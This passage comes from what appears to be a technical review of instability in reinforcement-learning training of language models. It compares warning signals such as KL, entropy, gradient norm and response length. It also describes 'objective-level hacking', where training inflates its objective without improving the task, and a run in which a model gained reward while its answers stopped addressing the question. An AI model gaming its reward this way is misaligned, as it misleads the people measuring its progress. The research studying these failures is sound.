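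The mismatch can also grow during training, even though the system copies the new weights to the sampler at every step. Dong, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Probing RLVR Training Instability through the Lens of Objective-Level Hacking*, offer an explanation based on experiments with a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model trained without a KL term. Because the text comes from the sampler, training in effect maximises the intended objective plus the covariance between a token's contribution to that objective and the ratio of the sampler's probability to the trainer's. Training can increase this covariance by raising the ratio on tokens that contribute more to the objective, which does not improve performance on the task.

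Correcting for the mismatch when weighting tokens slowed its growth, as this account predicts. Stricter clipping of individual tokens made it grow faster, although clipping is supposed to keep training stable.

### Which warning came first

A signal that changes before one collapse can change only after another has begun. In the second comparison in *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference*, the training reward of a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained with GRPO fell from about 0.87 to 0.40 over the first 650 steps. It partly recovered, dropped again after step 1,610 and was near zero by step 1,665. KL estimates stayed almost flat for the first 700 steps, and the gradient norm spiked only after the reward had begun to fall.

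Another run used the sampler's own probabilities in the update ratio. Its KL estimates rose noticeably, but its reward levelled off at about 0.4 and never reached zero. In the run that later collapsed completely, KL was flat during the early decline. This KL compares the policy with its own recent version, so the result is not a direct test of divergence from the reference model. It does show how an average over tokens can miss a harmful bias in the updates, which was visible when the researchers separated tokens with positive advantages from those with negative ones.

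Gradient norm gave a useful warning in the RLoop baseline, but in the fifth stage of Mei and colleagues' run its clearest change was a fall towards zero after the damage. An alarm based on gradient norm would need both an upper and a lower limit to catch both cases.

Entropy is just as inconsistent. It fell in Verma's software run but exploded in the failures that *LongCat-Next* describes, along with gradient norm and sampler mismatch. In the table from Mei and colleagues, entropy was lowest in the healthy first stage and never went below 0.87 in stage four, where benchmark scores halved. Low entropy can be harmless. Verma stopped one mixture-of-experts run at around step 50 because of an entropy limit, then resumed it, and its validation accuracy rose from 58.6% to 65.3%.

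*Beyond Precision* (2026) proposes response length instead, describing a surge in average length as a robust early sign of instability. Lowering the learning rate when the surge appeared stabilised training at several model sizes. But in Verma's software run the responses became much shorter, so a rule based only on a surge would have missed the collapse.

KL may be more useful for slower failures. In one pattern Verma describes, divergence from the reference climbs without limit over steps 100 to 300 while the training reward keeps rising and scores on held-out tests fall. Verma suggests a KL of about 0.5 as a starting limit but says teams should measure their own. Verma prefers to base automatic stopping on a combination of signals, such as low entropy, almost no spread in rewards and no improvement on held-out tests. A KL spike would count as a reason to stop only if held-out scores were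 also falling.

Verma says that dashboards usually show trouble 30 to 100 steps before the reward falls. Two of the software runs had collapsed by step 30, so any warning in those runs must have been shorter. No study seems to have compared all these signals, including divergence from a fixed reference, on one large set of runs and counted the false alarms. Until one does, the order in which the signals appeared in a few failures is weak evidence for choosing between them.

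### Losing instruction-following alone

All the collapses above were general failures. A model that writes only four tokens or random text has lost its other abilities along with instruction-following. IFEval might understate the damage, since a four-token reply satisfies "Use less than 487 words" and may also satisfy a ban on commas.

In a sudden loss of instruction-following alone, the model's compliance with instructions would drop within a few steps, but it would still solve its training task and write coherent text. No published run with a KL penalty appears to show this.

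The nearest case is the fourth stage of Mei and colleagues' run, which had a small penalty. The model still wrote grammatical text and earned more reward than before, but its responses no longer addressed the question. Scores on two of the three research benchmarks fell by 88%. This is a severe failure to follow instructions in the broad sense of doing what the user asked, but the benchmarks also measure research ability. The model was scored only at the end of each stage, so the decline could have taken a few steps or most of the stage. KL never exceeded 0.082 during that stage.

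Such a loss is possible in theory, because a violation that earns reward can spread quickly once the model starts sampling it, even when the optimum changes smoothly. The numerical faults and oversized updates described above, by contrast, affect everything the model writes.

The lack of documented cases may also be because researchers rarely look for them. Finding one would require measuring IFEval scores every few steps, alongside task accuracy and KL from a fixed reference. This would add little work to a large run. Dong and colleagues sample 16 responses to each of 128 problems at every training step, or 2,048 in total. Running IFEval's 541 prompts every ten steps would increase the number of responses by less than 3%.
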